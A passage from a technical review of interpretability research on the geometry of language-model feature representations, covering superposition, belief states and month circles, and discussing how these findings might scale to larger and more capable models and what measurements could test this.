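| Polytopes | Not found, but not properly searched for | Feature dimensionalities not measured | Evidence that models share dimensions, but not through polytopes |
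| Overlap proportional to 1/width | None predicted | Roughly matched | Link to the loss plausible but unproven |
| Belief states | Matched up to a linear map | High R², but high for some controls too | Edits shift predictions in artificial sequences |
| Clock | Circles, often with other periods | No direct comparison | Rotation not found |

The results that carried over best depend on the fewest details. Average overlap depends mainly on the numbers of vectors and dimensions, and any system that predicts a hidden process optimally has to track the belief state in some form. The polytopes, by contrast, depend on the exact loss, the readout and the feature statistics. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts also depends on few details, because its ripples require little more than attraction between neighbours and a shortage of dimensions.

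### Larger and later models

Most of the geometric evidence comes from models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and some of the best-known results come from GPT-2. Exceptions include Anthropic's studies of Claude models, whose sizes it has not published, and Liu and colleagues' measurements up to 70 billion parameters, which cover only the output vectors and the loss. Extending the other findings from these smaller models to larger ones requires the same kind of argument as extending toy-model results to language models.

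Some findings are easier to extend to larger models than others. If correlations in text produce the circle of months, a larger model trained on similar text should have one too. Findings that depend on crowding, or how many features share each dimension, are less certain to carry over. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla family grew as width to the power of 2.52, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters would be about six times as wide. If Gemma 2 2B were widened by that factor, it would have 18 vocabulary tokens per dimension instead of 111. But a larger model may also represent many more rare features, so its features could be more crowded even with fewer tokens per dimension.

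According to Liu and colleagues, models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth. They expect the loss from processing to matter more at that scale. If so, the match between loss and width could no longer hold, even if the overlaps still follow 1/m.

Capability may also be a better basis for comparing models than size. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how different contexts shift the activations for about 1,000 words, and how closely each model's pattern of shifts resembled that of Qwen2.5-32B. Among the models with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the resemblance had a correlation of 0.78 with the score but only 0.31 with size. With a second measure, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.67. Because Qwen2.5-32B had the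 highest MMLU score, these results show only that more capable models resemble the most capable one in the set. They don't show that all the models approach a particular shape. Hu and colleagues also excluded instruction-tuned models in case the tuning had shifted their representations, so geometry found in a base model may differ from that of the chat model built on it.

Even among small models, results can change with size. On 10 of the 20 processes with a two-token vocabulary, the smallest model that Balcells and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-E2B, predicted no better than a rule that looks back one token.

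The most useful next step would be to repeat these measurements at several sizes within one model family, so that the tokenizer and training text vary as little as possible. Hu and colleagues included six sizes of Qwen2.5 to allow such comparisons, and their models from the older Pythia family range from 0.4 to 12 billion parameters. At each size, researchers could measure the lowest cosine between each rare dictionary feature and any other, how much more neighbouring months overlap than opposite ones, and how far the R² for belief states exceeds that of the control sequences.

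Digons should be easier to find in wider models, because chance overlaps shrink as 1/√d while a digon's cosine stays at −1. But the dictionaries would have to cover rare features equally well at every model size, or a change in the dictionary could be mistaken for a change in the model. Plotting each measurement against both width and test scores would help separate the effects of size from those of capability. Released models usually differ in both depth and width, so researchers would also need to train a few that differ only in width.
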